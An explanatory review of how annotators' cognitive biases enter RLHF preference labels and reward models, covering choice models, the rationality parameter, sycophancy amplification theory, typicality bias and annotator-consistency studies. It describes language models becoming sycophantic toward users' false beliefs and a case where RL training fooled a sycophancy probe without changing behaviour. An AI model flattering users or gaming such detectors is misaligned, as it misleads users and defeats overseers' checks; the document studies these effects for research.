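# Human cognitive biases in RLHF preference data and reward models, and corrections that change the assumed rationality

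## How human choices become a reward, and what "rational" means there

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is reasonable. People only have to say which of two answers they prefer. Lambert gives a practical reason for this in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the method, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The method treats people's choices as correct apart from random slips. But people also make predictable mistakes, and collecting more of their judgments does not average these out.

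### From comparisons to a trained model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the procedure to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per decision. One neural network learned to predict their choices, and another learned to act in ways that the first scored highly. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a new behaviour such as a backflip.

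For a language model the steps are these:

1. Annotators read a prompt and two answers to it, and choose one. The record of that choice is a preference label.
2. Developers train a reward model on the labels. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, and training adjusts it until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones.
3. Developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting behaviour.

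Turning human choices into a reward discards a good deal of information. Lambert describes how some early projects had annotators mark their preference on an eight-point scale, from much better to much worse, but kept only which answer they preferred when training the reward model. The chosen answer is only the better of the two offered, and both may be wrong. In the slides for *Lecture 8* of a related course, Lambert lists what the single reward number combines: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotator's psychology and the interface they worked in. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the assumptions behind this back through economics and control theory, including the assumptions that every preference can be measured and that a higher score means better behaviour.

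The penalty in the last step is usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives the form that the ideal trained model then takes. With π₀ for the starting model, π for the trained one and τ for the optimisation strength, it is

π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × exp(τ × r(answer))

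So each answer's new probability is its old one multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. If one answer scores 1 point above another, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of 2.7 at τ = 1 and 148 at τ = 5. Small errors in the reward can therefore cause large differences in behaviour when a developer optimises strongly for that reward.

Best-of-N is a simpler way to use a reward model that skips the last step. The developer draws N answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling filters answers in the same way, then trains the language model on the ones it keeps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists WebGPT, an early question-answering system, and the Llama 2 chat models among the projects that sampled and filtered answers with a reward model.

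### The choice formula

To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The standard one says that each answer has a latent reward r, the value the annotator places on it, and that the chance of choosing answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably choices follow the difference in reward. The table gives the chance of choosing the better answer.

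| β | Reward difference of 1 | Reward difference of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

When β = 0, a person is equally likely to choose either answer. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a very large β turns each label into a hard constraint that the chosen answer must have at least as much reward as the other.

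The formula has several origins. Zermelo published it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry arrived at it independently in 1952, according to *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities* (2026). Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The psychologist Luce derived it in 1959 from the axiom that the odds of choosing A over B should not depend on which other options are available. The usual name in robotics and machine learning, "Boltzmann rationality", comes from physics, where the same exponential expression gives the probability that a system occupies a state of a given energy. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person settles for an option within some margin of the best, where a wider margin means a lower β.

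Pitis retraces the argument from Luce's axiom, which implies that the odds of A over B, multiplied by the odds of B over C, equal the odds of A over C. If the odds depend only on the difference in rewards, then adding differences must multiply odds. Among rising curves only the exponential does that, and it makes the probability of choosing A a logistic function of the difference. But the argument needs a third option. An RLHF annotator normally sees only two, and with two, any rising curve satisfies the axiom. Thurstone had already proposed one based on the normal distribution in 1927. Whether people choose according to the logistic curve is "essentially an empirical question", as *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) puts it, and developers mostly use the curve because it is convenient and fits tolerably.

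Under the formula, mistakes become very rare when one option is far better. Real people still make occasional mistakes, so the 2017 algorithm by Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, however obvious the choice.

Here, "rational" means only that a person reliably picks the option with the higher reward, which the developer infers from those picks. An annotator who always prefers the answer with more exclamation marks therefore counts as highly rational, and the inferred reward favors exclamation marks.

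### Why a shared β changes only the scale

β enters the formula only as a multiplier of the reward difference. A difference of 2 with β = 1 and a difference of 1 with β = 2 both give an 88.1% chance of choosing the better answer. No quantity of labels can tell these cases apart, so choices fix only the product. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), on adapting models to individual users, removes the ambiguity by decree, requiring the weights that make up the reward to sum to 1. The zero point is just as free, since adding a constant to every reward leaves every difference as it was.

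If a developer fits the same labels with β = 1 and then with β = 5, the best-fitting rewards are a fifth as large the second time. Both sets of rewards predict the same choices and rank the answers in the same order, so best-of-N keeps the same answers. In reinforcement learning, the smaller rewards have less effect on the language model, but multiplying τ by five restores the effect. Pitis concludes that tuning β and τ separately is redundant, and that claims about the right temperature (the inverse of β) are meaningless until the scale of the reward is fixed.

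Actual training runs can depart from this a little, for instance when a developer stops early or penalises large weights. If experimenters change β and leave τ alone, the language model ends up nearer to its starting point or further from it, and they can mistake this for an effect of assuming that people are more or less rational.

The equivalence holds only if all labels share the same β. Some researchers let β vary by annotator or question. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lets β vary with the answer the annotator chose.

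The meaning of β varies between papers. It can be the rationality parameter, the optimisation strength, or the coefficient on the KL penalty, where a higher value means weaker optimisation. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model, uses β for the penalty coefficient.

| Quantity | Effect of a larger value | Written as β by |
|---|---|---|
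| Rationality parameter (β) | Choices follow reward more reliably | Jeon and colleagues; Horter and colleagues |
| Optimisation strength (τ) | Language model moves further from its start | Pitis |
| Penalty coefficient (1/τ) | Language model stays closer to its start | Papers on direct preference optimisation; Horter and colleagues, in their training settings |

The letter τ also has different meanings in different papers. *The Missing Coefficients* uses it for the temperature of human choice, and Horter and colleagues use it in their settings for a threshold on bias scores.

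### Cognitive bias, and three things it is not

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment from a stated standard, such as logic, probability or the person's own considered view. By the last standard, an annotator's liking for long answers is a bias if they would prefer shorter ones on reflection, and a taste if they would not.

The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. In this two-option version, 85% of respondents chose the second, according to Charness, Karni and Levin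 (2010). This is an error, called the conjunction fallacy, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable than the first. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge by resemblance, and the description resembles a feminist much more than it resembles a bank teller.

Some psychologists dispute how much of the 85% is error. A respondent may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, as it might in conversation, and on that reading the popular answer doesn't violate the rules of probability. The fallacy is also much rarer when the question asks about numbers of women instead of probabilities. The same doubt applies to preference labels, because a choice that looks biased may be a sensible answer to a slightly different question.

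Random errors don't consistently favor one option, so collecting more labels makes the right answer clearer. If a hundred annotators all know the right answer but respond at random a tenth of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, about 95 of their labels will be right. But if a hundred annotators answer as Tversky and Kahneman's respondents did, 85 will choose the wrong option, and at β = 1 the best-fitting reward for that option is 1.73 points higher than for the right one. Lowering β to 0.1, which assumes less rational annotators, widens the gap to 17.3 points in the same wrong direction. At every positive β, the formula makes the better option the more likely choice, so it gives the higher reward to whatever most people choose and cannot represent people who predictably pick the worse option. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, models both kinds of error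 in its simulated teachers. It flips some of their choices at random and uses a separate term for short-sightedness, such as paying most attention to the end of a clip.

Lack of knowledge differs from bias. An annotator who doesn't know whether a drug dose is safe may guess, and telling them the safe dose corrects the choice. The people who judged Linda already had the information they needed. So does the physician in an example from Horter and colleagues, who fixes on an early diagnosis of asthma and discounts later signs of heart failure. In practice, ignorance and bias mix. An annotator who can't check the dose may choose the answer that sounds more confident, and their errors are then systematic.

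Annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong. If 60 out of 100 prefer blunt feedback and 40 prefer it gentle, the formula at β = 1 gives bluntness a reward 0.41 higher. It would give the same figure if all 100 were close to indifferent and split the same way. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) describes one common reading of the formula, in which everyone shares a public utility and each person adds a private one that counts as noise, so real differences in taste are treated as noise too.

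### The same fallacy in a preference label

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which is more likely next year: that a flood closes the road into town, or that heavy spring rain causes a flood that closes it. One answer picks the flood from any cause and explains in a sentence that this includes floods caused by rain. The other picks the flood caused by spring rain and describes the soaked fields, the rising river and the low bridge. The second answer is wrong but reads better. An annotator in a hurry chooses it for the same reason people choose the feminist bank teller in the Linda problem, and the label records only which answer the annotator chose.

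The reward model might learn something narrow from such labels, about floods or about this kind of question. It might also learn to give vivid causal detail a high score wherever it appears, and the last step of training would then push the language model towards such detail in medical and legal answers. The first question is therefore whether systematic errors of judgment carry over from the labels into the reward model, and from there into the language model. The second is whether developers can reduce the damage by changing how rational they assume annotators to be. Choosing a different constant for β would not be enough, because a shared β only rescales the reward.

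## Theory: when a bias in the labels becomes a bias in the model

### Errors that fade and errors that add up

Suppose 70% of annotators truly prefer the better of two answers, and one label in five flips at random, for instance because someone clicks the wrong button. The better answer keeps 80% of its votes and gains 20% of the other answer's, so 62% of the labels still favour it. At β = 1, the difference in reward shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49, but the better answer still has the higher reward. With 101 labels, it has a majority more than 99% of the time.

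Now suppose that nobody misclicks, but a shared liking for vivid detail leads 25 of every 100 annotators to switch from the better answer to the worse one, leaving the better answer with 45% of the labels. The worse answer then wins the majority about 84% of the time with 101 labels and 99.9% of the time with 1,001, so collecting more labels makes the wrong ranking more likely.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, study a version of direct preference optimisation that corrects for a known rate ε of random label flips. They prove that the flips multiply the bound on the method's error by 1/(1 − 2ε). A flip rate of 20% raises the bound by two thirds, and a rate of 40% multiplies it by five. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so 2.8 times as many labels make up for a 20% flip rate. The proof assumes the same flip rate on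 every comparison, which fails if annotators attend more closely to some comparisons than to others.

Reward models in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also performed well despite random labels. On RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, they reached 80.4% accuracy when a quarter of their training labels were random, 75.7% at half and 72.2% at three quarters. Accuracy fell to 53.2%, close to guessing, only when all the labels were random. Real annotators may not err so evenly, since their inconsistencies lean towards permissive judgments of harm, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026).

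*BA-DPO* (2026) shows why a bias that annotators share passes from the labels to the model. It splits each annotator's bias into a part common to all annotators and a part specific to that annotator. The common part depends only on the prompt and the answer, as a reward does, so a reward can represent it exactly. The individual part depends on who is labelling, which the language model is not given, so no single reward can represent it.

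Even a small bias shared across annotators can bias the model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers annotators under strain, for example from reading disturbing material, who might favour answers that offer immediate comfort. Suppose strain affects a fifth of the labels and moves those choices by 15 percentage points. Overall support for the comforting answer then rises from 50% to 53%, and its reward rises by 0.12 relative to the alternative. At an optimisation strength of τ = 10, this multiplies the odds that the model gives the comforting answer rather than the alternative by 3.3.

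The annotators don't have to influence each other for this to happen. If they work in groups under the same conditions, their labels also carry less information than the same number of independent labels would. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The grouping doesn't change their average bias. All of these figures are illustrative, since Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer strain as a hypothesis and have not measured its effect on preference labels.

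### How optimisation enlarges a lean

The most complete theory of the path from labels to behaviour concerns sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief at the cost of accuracy or sound judgment. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, count only agreement with false beliefs. They first take the reward as given and calculate how optimising for it changes the language model's behaviour. They then ask which labels would produce such a reward. (They write β for the optimisation strength, τ here.)

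As in the previous section, the ideal trained model gives each answer a weight of exp(τr). Let g be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for any other answer. Then

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(g, exp(τr)) / Z

The covariance is over the answers of the base model (the model before this training), and Z is the average weight of those answers. Agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive, that is, when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting ones. The same equation holds for any other measurable feature of an answer, such as length or vivid detail.

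For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the equation becomes

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the base model's rate of agreement, m₁ is the average weight of agreeing answers and m₀ that of correcting answers.

Suppose the base model agrees with a false belief in 30% of its answers, and raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 60% of the time. For simplicity, assume that all agreeing answers have the same reward, and likewise all correcting ones. At β = 1, the reward gap, the reward of an agreeing answer minus that of a correcting one, is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At τ = 1, an agreeing answer has 1.5 times the weight of a correcting one, so odds of 30 to 70 become 45 to 70, and agreement rises to 39%. At τ = 5, the ratio of the weights is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and agreement rises to 76%, which is higher than the 60% rate at which raters chose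 it.

The table repeats the calculation for base models that are surer of the truth.

| Base model agrees in | τ = 1 | τ = 5 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of answers | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 1% of answers | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |
| 0.1% of answers | 0.15% | 0.8% | 5% |

A base model that is already sure of its answer barely shifts at moderate optimisation strength, because it produces few agreeing answers for training to promote. In the equation, this is the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when the base model agrees 30% of the time and 0.01 when it agrees 1% of the time. Shapira and colleagues write that confidence in the right answer effectively eliminates the amplification. But in the table, a model that initially agreed 1% of the time agrees more than a third of the time at τ = 10, which suggests that the protection depends on the optimisation strength.

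Such strengths are normal. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set the penalty coefficient between 0.01 and 0.1, which corresponds to a τ of 10 to 100. They calculate that if 80% of people prefer one of two answers, and the base model gives both equally often, the ideal trained model at τ = 10 gives the popular one 99.9999% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case, in which one answer gets all the probability, "preference collapse". Actual training only approximates the ideal model, so optimisation pushes a model towards these figures, but it may not reach them.

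The same sharpening helps when raters disagree only because of random error. Slocum and colleagues compare it to a majority vote. In the example with misclicks, 62% of labels favoured the better answer. At τ = 5, a model that started out giving both answers equally often would give the better one 92% of the time. In the example with the shared liking for vivid detail, 45% of labels favoured the better answer, and after the same training the model would give it 27% of the time.

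### Weak optimisation, strong optimisation and best-of-N

When τ is small, exp(τr) is close to 1 + τr, and the change in agreement is close to τ × p(1 − p) × the reward gap. Whether agreement rises or falls then depends only on which group of answers has the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues call this the mean-gap condition. In the worked example, the approximation gives 38.5% at τ = 1, while the exact value is 39.1%. At τ = 10 it gives 115%, which is impossible.

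When optimisation is strong, the gap in average reward can also indicate the wrong direction of change. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a simple construction, illustrated here with added numbers. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while one in twenty correcting answers has a reward of 5 and the rest have 0, for an average of 0.25. The reward gap favours agreement by 0.75, and at τ = 0.5 agreement rises from a base rate of 30% to 31%. But at τ = 1 the few highly rewarded corrections each have a weight of 148, and agreement falls to 12%. In the same way, a few very highly rewarded agreeing answers could turn a model that was becoming more accurate towards sycophancy, and an auditor who knows only the average rewards can't rule this out.

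Best-of-N has its own version of the covariance result. Let U be an answer's rank, the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than it does. Then

change in the rate of agreement = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

With N = 16, an answer at the very top of the ranking is 16 times as likely to appear as before, while one in the middle almost disappears. So agreement rises when agreeing answers are overrepresented at the top. Only the order of the rewards matters, not the size of the differences between them. If every agreeing answer scored even slightly above every correcting one, best-of-4 would raise a model's agreement rate from 30% to 76%, because it would return a correction only when all four draws were corrections. In practice the scores of the two groups overlap, which weakens the effect. This result is exact for best-of-N, whereas the results for a trained model assume that training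 reaches its ideal endpoint.

### From labels to the reward gap

The last step connects people's choices to the reward gap. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create a gap between the two groups. For each such mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues take the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer, convert it to log-odds, and average over pairs. They call the result the mixed-pair bias statistic. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula from the previous section and the reward model fits their choices perfectly, the statistic equals the reward gap. In the worked example, the statistic is ln 1.5.

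Even when raters usually choose agreeing answers over corrections, corrections can have the higher average reward, because the reward depends on the log-odds of those choices. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mild, and raters choose each of them over a correction 60% of the time. The tenth endorses something plainly dangerous, and raters choose it 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons with corrections. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the mild answers and −4.60 for the dangerous one, and their weighted average is −0.09, so corrections have a slightly higher average reward. Agreeing answers can also lose most comparisons and still have the higher average reward.

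Real choices may not fit the formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which raters mostly prefer B to D, D to C, and C to B, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. The mixed-pair statistic in this case is 0.32 in favour of agreement, yet the best-fitting rewards favour correction by 0.07. This kind of mismatch between the model of human choice assumed in training and the way people really choose is called misspecification.

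They also prove a limit on how much fitting error can lower the reward gap. If the actual and fitted shares for mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, each percentage point of average error lowers the gap by at most about 0.11. In the worked example, this bound keeps the gap above 0.18 in favour of agreement when the average error is 2 points, but at 4 points it no longer guarantees that the gap favours agreement.

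All of this assumes unlimited labels and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models learn from a limited sample and must generalise across prompts. A bias in some comparisons could therefore spread to prompts where raters had none, or the model could fail to learn it. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that such approximations may alter the predicted effects.

Balancing the topics in a dataset wouldn't remove this bias, because the bias is towards the user's stance and not towards one side of a debate. Raters may favour agreement with a user who thinks a tax is too high and also with one who thinks it is too low. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. Agreement can seem kinder and more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief, or the rater may share the belief and prefer the answer that matches it. If the second reason is important, people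 who label answers to their own prompts should produce more sycophantic rewards than people who label answers to someone else's. Shapira and colleagues do not test this conjecture.

### A test on public reward models

To test whether such reward gaps exist, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from SycophancyEval, a collection of prompts in which the user expresses a belief. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, for instance by asking whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and hesitantly guessing that it does. In others the user challenges the model's first answer by asking whether it is sure.

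Each prompt had 64 answers generated under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to be accurate and correct any mistake. Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

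They then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to new answers from a different language model. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts with a positive gap and fell with N on prompts with a negative gap. They also found that one language model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before, as others have found in deployed models.

The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so they may differ in tone and length as well as content. Shapira and colleagues did not control for these differences, so part of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style. At least one of their prompts has no false belief to correct, since the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. They also used the same reward model to define the two groups of prompts and to select the answers, which makes the best-of-N result less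 surprising. The result still shows that a gap measured on artificial answers predicts what happens with ordinary ones.

The experiment uses reward models that were already trained, so it cannot show that biased labels caused the gaps. A reward model could also favour agreement because it fails to identify a correct answer.

### A liking for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, apply similar reasoning to a different bias and look for it in human ratings. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. Zhang and colleagues propose that annotators therefore favour typical text, and model the reward as

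r = true value + α × ln π₀(answer)

plus a noise term. Here π₀ is the base model's probability for the answer, which serves as a measure of how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal trained model raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + ατ. Among answers of equal true value, typical ones become more common and unusual ones disappear. If one joke is twice as likely as another under the base model, and ατ = 4, the trained model tells it 32 times as often.

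To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for how correct and how helpful each answer is. Among 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another.

This is direct evidence that human ratings favour typical text, but it is less clear that the preference is a bias. Typical text may be easier to read, and a reader could reasonably call it more helpful for that reason, even on reflection. The estimates also use the log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Inserting 0.57 into the exponent unchanged would therefore be incorrect, and could greatly overstate the sharpening for long answers.

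### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. It leaves the labels and the assumed rationality of the raters alone, and subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. For a single prompt, the right penalty is

λ = (1/τ) × ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if that number is negative. In the worked example λ is ln 1.5 at every optimisation strength. It cancels the reward gap, and the trained model agrees in 30% of its answers, as the base model did. The penalty stops training from adding sycophancy but does not remove what was there before.

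The paper proves that this correction is the smallest possible, in that it yields the model with the lowest KL divergence from the result of uncorrected training, among all models that agree no more often than the base model. The odds between any two agreeing answers stay as uncorrected training would set them, and so do the odds between any two answers that correct the user. The ideal penalty differs from prompt to prompt and is impractical to calculate at scale, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts. This penalty prevents a rise in agreement only on average, so agreement can still rise on some prompts.

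A developer who wants to use the penalty must know which prompts contain a false belief. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) shows how much such knowledge can help in an idealised setting where feedback is biased in only a small fraction of contexts. If something flags those contexts, a learner can concentrate its questions there and resolve them with a simple majority test.

The developer also needs a reliable agreement detector. This could be an LLM judge (a language model that assesses answers in place of a person) or a linear probe (a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity). Agreement is often implicit, for example when an answer mentions only the facts that suit the user. Any detector will make mistakes, and optimisation favours answers that exploit them.

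Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a penalty of this kind. They trained a probe to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. To test it, they asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked the poem, and had GPT-4 judge how positive the feedback was. As N increased to 32 in best-of-N sampling, the feedback depended more on the user's opinion under the original reward and less under the penalised one. They caution that probes can be brittle.

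Best-of-N can only choose among answers that the model already gives. Reinforcement learning changes the model, which gives it more opportunity to find answers that the probe scores wrongly. *Do Persona Vectors Track Sycophancy Under RL Fine-Tuning?*, a student project by Carneiro, reports a case of this. Training with a penalty based on a sycophancy probe lowered the probe's reading by more than one standard deviation, but an LLM judge found no significant change in behaviour. The project covers one model and one task, and Carneiro does not conclude that such penalties are a bad idea in general.

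Papadatos and Freedman set the size of their penalty so that it varied three quarters as much between answers as the original reward did, rather than using the smallest sufficient penalty. Their experiment therefore supports penalising agreement but doesn't show whether a minimal penalty preserves more of what is useful in the reward than a cruder one. Shapira and colleagues proved that their penalty is minimal but left measuring its practical benefit to future work.

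## Studies of annotators: how far their labels reflect stable judgments

The theory in the previous section assumes that the labels are biased. To find out whether they are, researchers have to study the annotators, much as survey researchers study their respondents. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly a survey, since developers select people, ask them questions and pool their answers. They find that current practice falls short of survey standards on whose views the annotators represent, whether a question measures what the developer wants to know, and how developers pool and interpret the answers. They also compare RLHF to content moderation, because RLHF directly determines which outputs a developer permits or suppresses. Developers also tell annotators what counts as good behaviour, so an annotator who follows the instructions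 closely may be reporting the developer's preference rather than their own.

A short course by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) applies the standard list of survey errors to labelling. One of these errors occurs when a label doesn't reflect the intended concept. If a developer asks which answer is "better", meaning more accurate, and an annotator takes it to mean friendlier, the annotator's sincere label will measure friendliness instead of accuracy.

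### Four kinds of response

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave unrelated answers, which suggests that many had no opinion and answered anyway. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suspect that the same happens in preference data, especially when the question concerns values. They sort annotators' responses into four kinds. The examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored language models' answers on a 100-point scale. In each example, the same annotator scored the same answer more than once.

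| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example and scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view, only a task to complete | A routine reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeats the user's message: 47, 1 | 4 |
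| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps still unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63, 85 | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether an annotator's label reflects a genuine preference. A researcher can repeat an item later, reword it, change the order of presentation, or ask about several items that involve the same value. An annotator with a genuine preference should answer consistently.

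These tests measure stability, not freedom from bias. An annotator who always chooses the more vivid answer would pass all four. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, two annotators may also consistently read "helpful" in different ways, one as "informative" and the other as "comforting", and both would pass. An annotator who fails may only be adding random error, not bias.

### Scoring the same answer twice

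To find the cases in the table, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for pairs of near-identical prompts that the same annotator had scored. In 136 of 683 pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. But the search matched only the prompts, and in 71 of the 136 pairs the answers were not identical, so the annotator could reasonably have scored them differently. Requiring the same prompt, answer and model left 44 cases, with an average score difference of 35 points.

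A robustness check in the paper's appendix uses the same similarity threshold but finds 43,933 pairs, of which 55% differ by at least 15 points. The paper does not reconcile the two rates. Neither rate measures how often people contradict themselves about an identical answer, because Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 cases without counting the identical answers that received similar scores.

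The split into four kinds also depends on the judgment of Ghafouri and colleagues. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges counted as non-attitudes, largely because the coding rules require coders to judge whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. Still, some annotators clearly gave very different scores to the same reply. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that carelessness explains all of this, since inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks.

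### Rewording the question

Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. Its annotators judge requests rather than answers, so the evidence bears more on safety training than on ordinary comparisons between answers. The researchers found seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave them 673 pairs of ratings from 100 annotators. They considered three of the seven prompt pairs to be the same request in different words.

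| Request, in two wordings | Mean rating, first wording | Mean rating, second wording | Annotators whose ratings differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding the safety systems of a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

The second and third rows have similar values in the last column but different consequences for training. Many annotators changed their rating of the security request, some up and some down, and the average moved by only one point. The average for the reactor request fell by 15 points, so recruiting more annotators would not remove the effect of the wording. One annotator rated the first version of the reactor request 100 and the second 0.

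A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and readers could disagree. For example, one version of the security request rules out exploiting the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps. In the remaining four pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse, such as a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. In 8% of these ratings, the annotator scored the worse prompt as less harmful by more than 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 participants on two reworded pairs and found a statistically significant shift for one pair.

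### What filtering removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points. The filter does not use repeated or reworded questions. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they then calculated

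inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / expected variance in random sets of their ratings

A ratio well below 1 means that the annotator rates prompts on the same theme similarly. The threshold was the median, so the filter removed about half of the annotators. The researchers found the majority verdicts by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and counting a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful".

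Both headline figures, 13.2 points and 18.7%, overstate the filter's effect. The 13.2 points are the difference between the means of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. With halves of equal size, removing one moves the overall mean by about 6.6 points. The appendix reports that the majority changed on 17 of PluriHarms's 150 prompts (11%) when only the consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the inconsistent half did. Together, the two counts equal 18.7% of the prompts, which suggests that the headline figure adds the results of two opposite filters.

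It is also unclear whether the filter removes errors or opinions. An annotator might rate a question about a bank executive's degree at 5 and a request for schoolchildren's personal details at 90. Both concern privacy, so the wide spread counts against the annotator, even if they would give the same ratings a month later. Someone who rates every privacy question at 80 looks more consistent but may be paying less attention to the details.

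Annotators with high ratios tended to give lower harm ratings (correlation −0.65), which is the lean towards permissiveness mentioned in the previous section. The scale may explain part of this, because someone who rates most prompts on a serious theme near 100 has little room to vary. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio, so the filter doesn't appear to exclude a particular social group. But it does exclude many people who see less harm, and there is no independent measure of harm to show that they are wrong.

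Asking annotators the same questions twice would help to settle this. If the excluded annotators gave the same ratings both times, the filter would be removing stable opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They leave open whether filtering improves the reward model.

Whether a developer may drop unusual annotators also depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. If they extend the developer's own judgments to new cases, the developer can overrule anyone who departs from those judgments. If they provide evidence, the developer can favour experts on questions of fact, but disagreement is part of the answer when the question is what a community finds offensive. If they represent the public and have some authority over how the model behaves,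 dropping people for unusual views undermines that authority.

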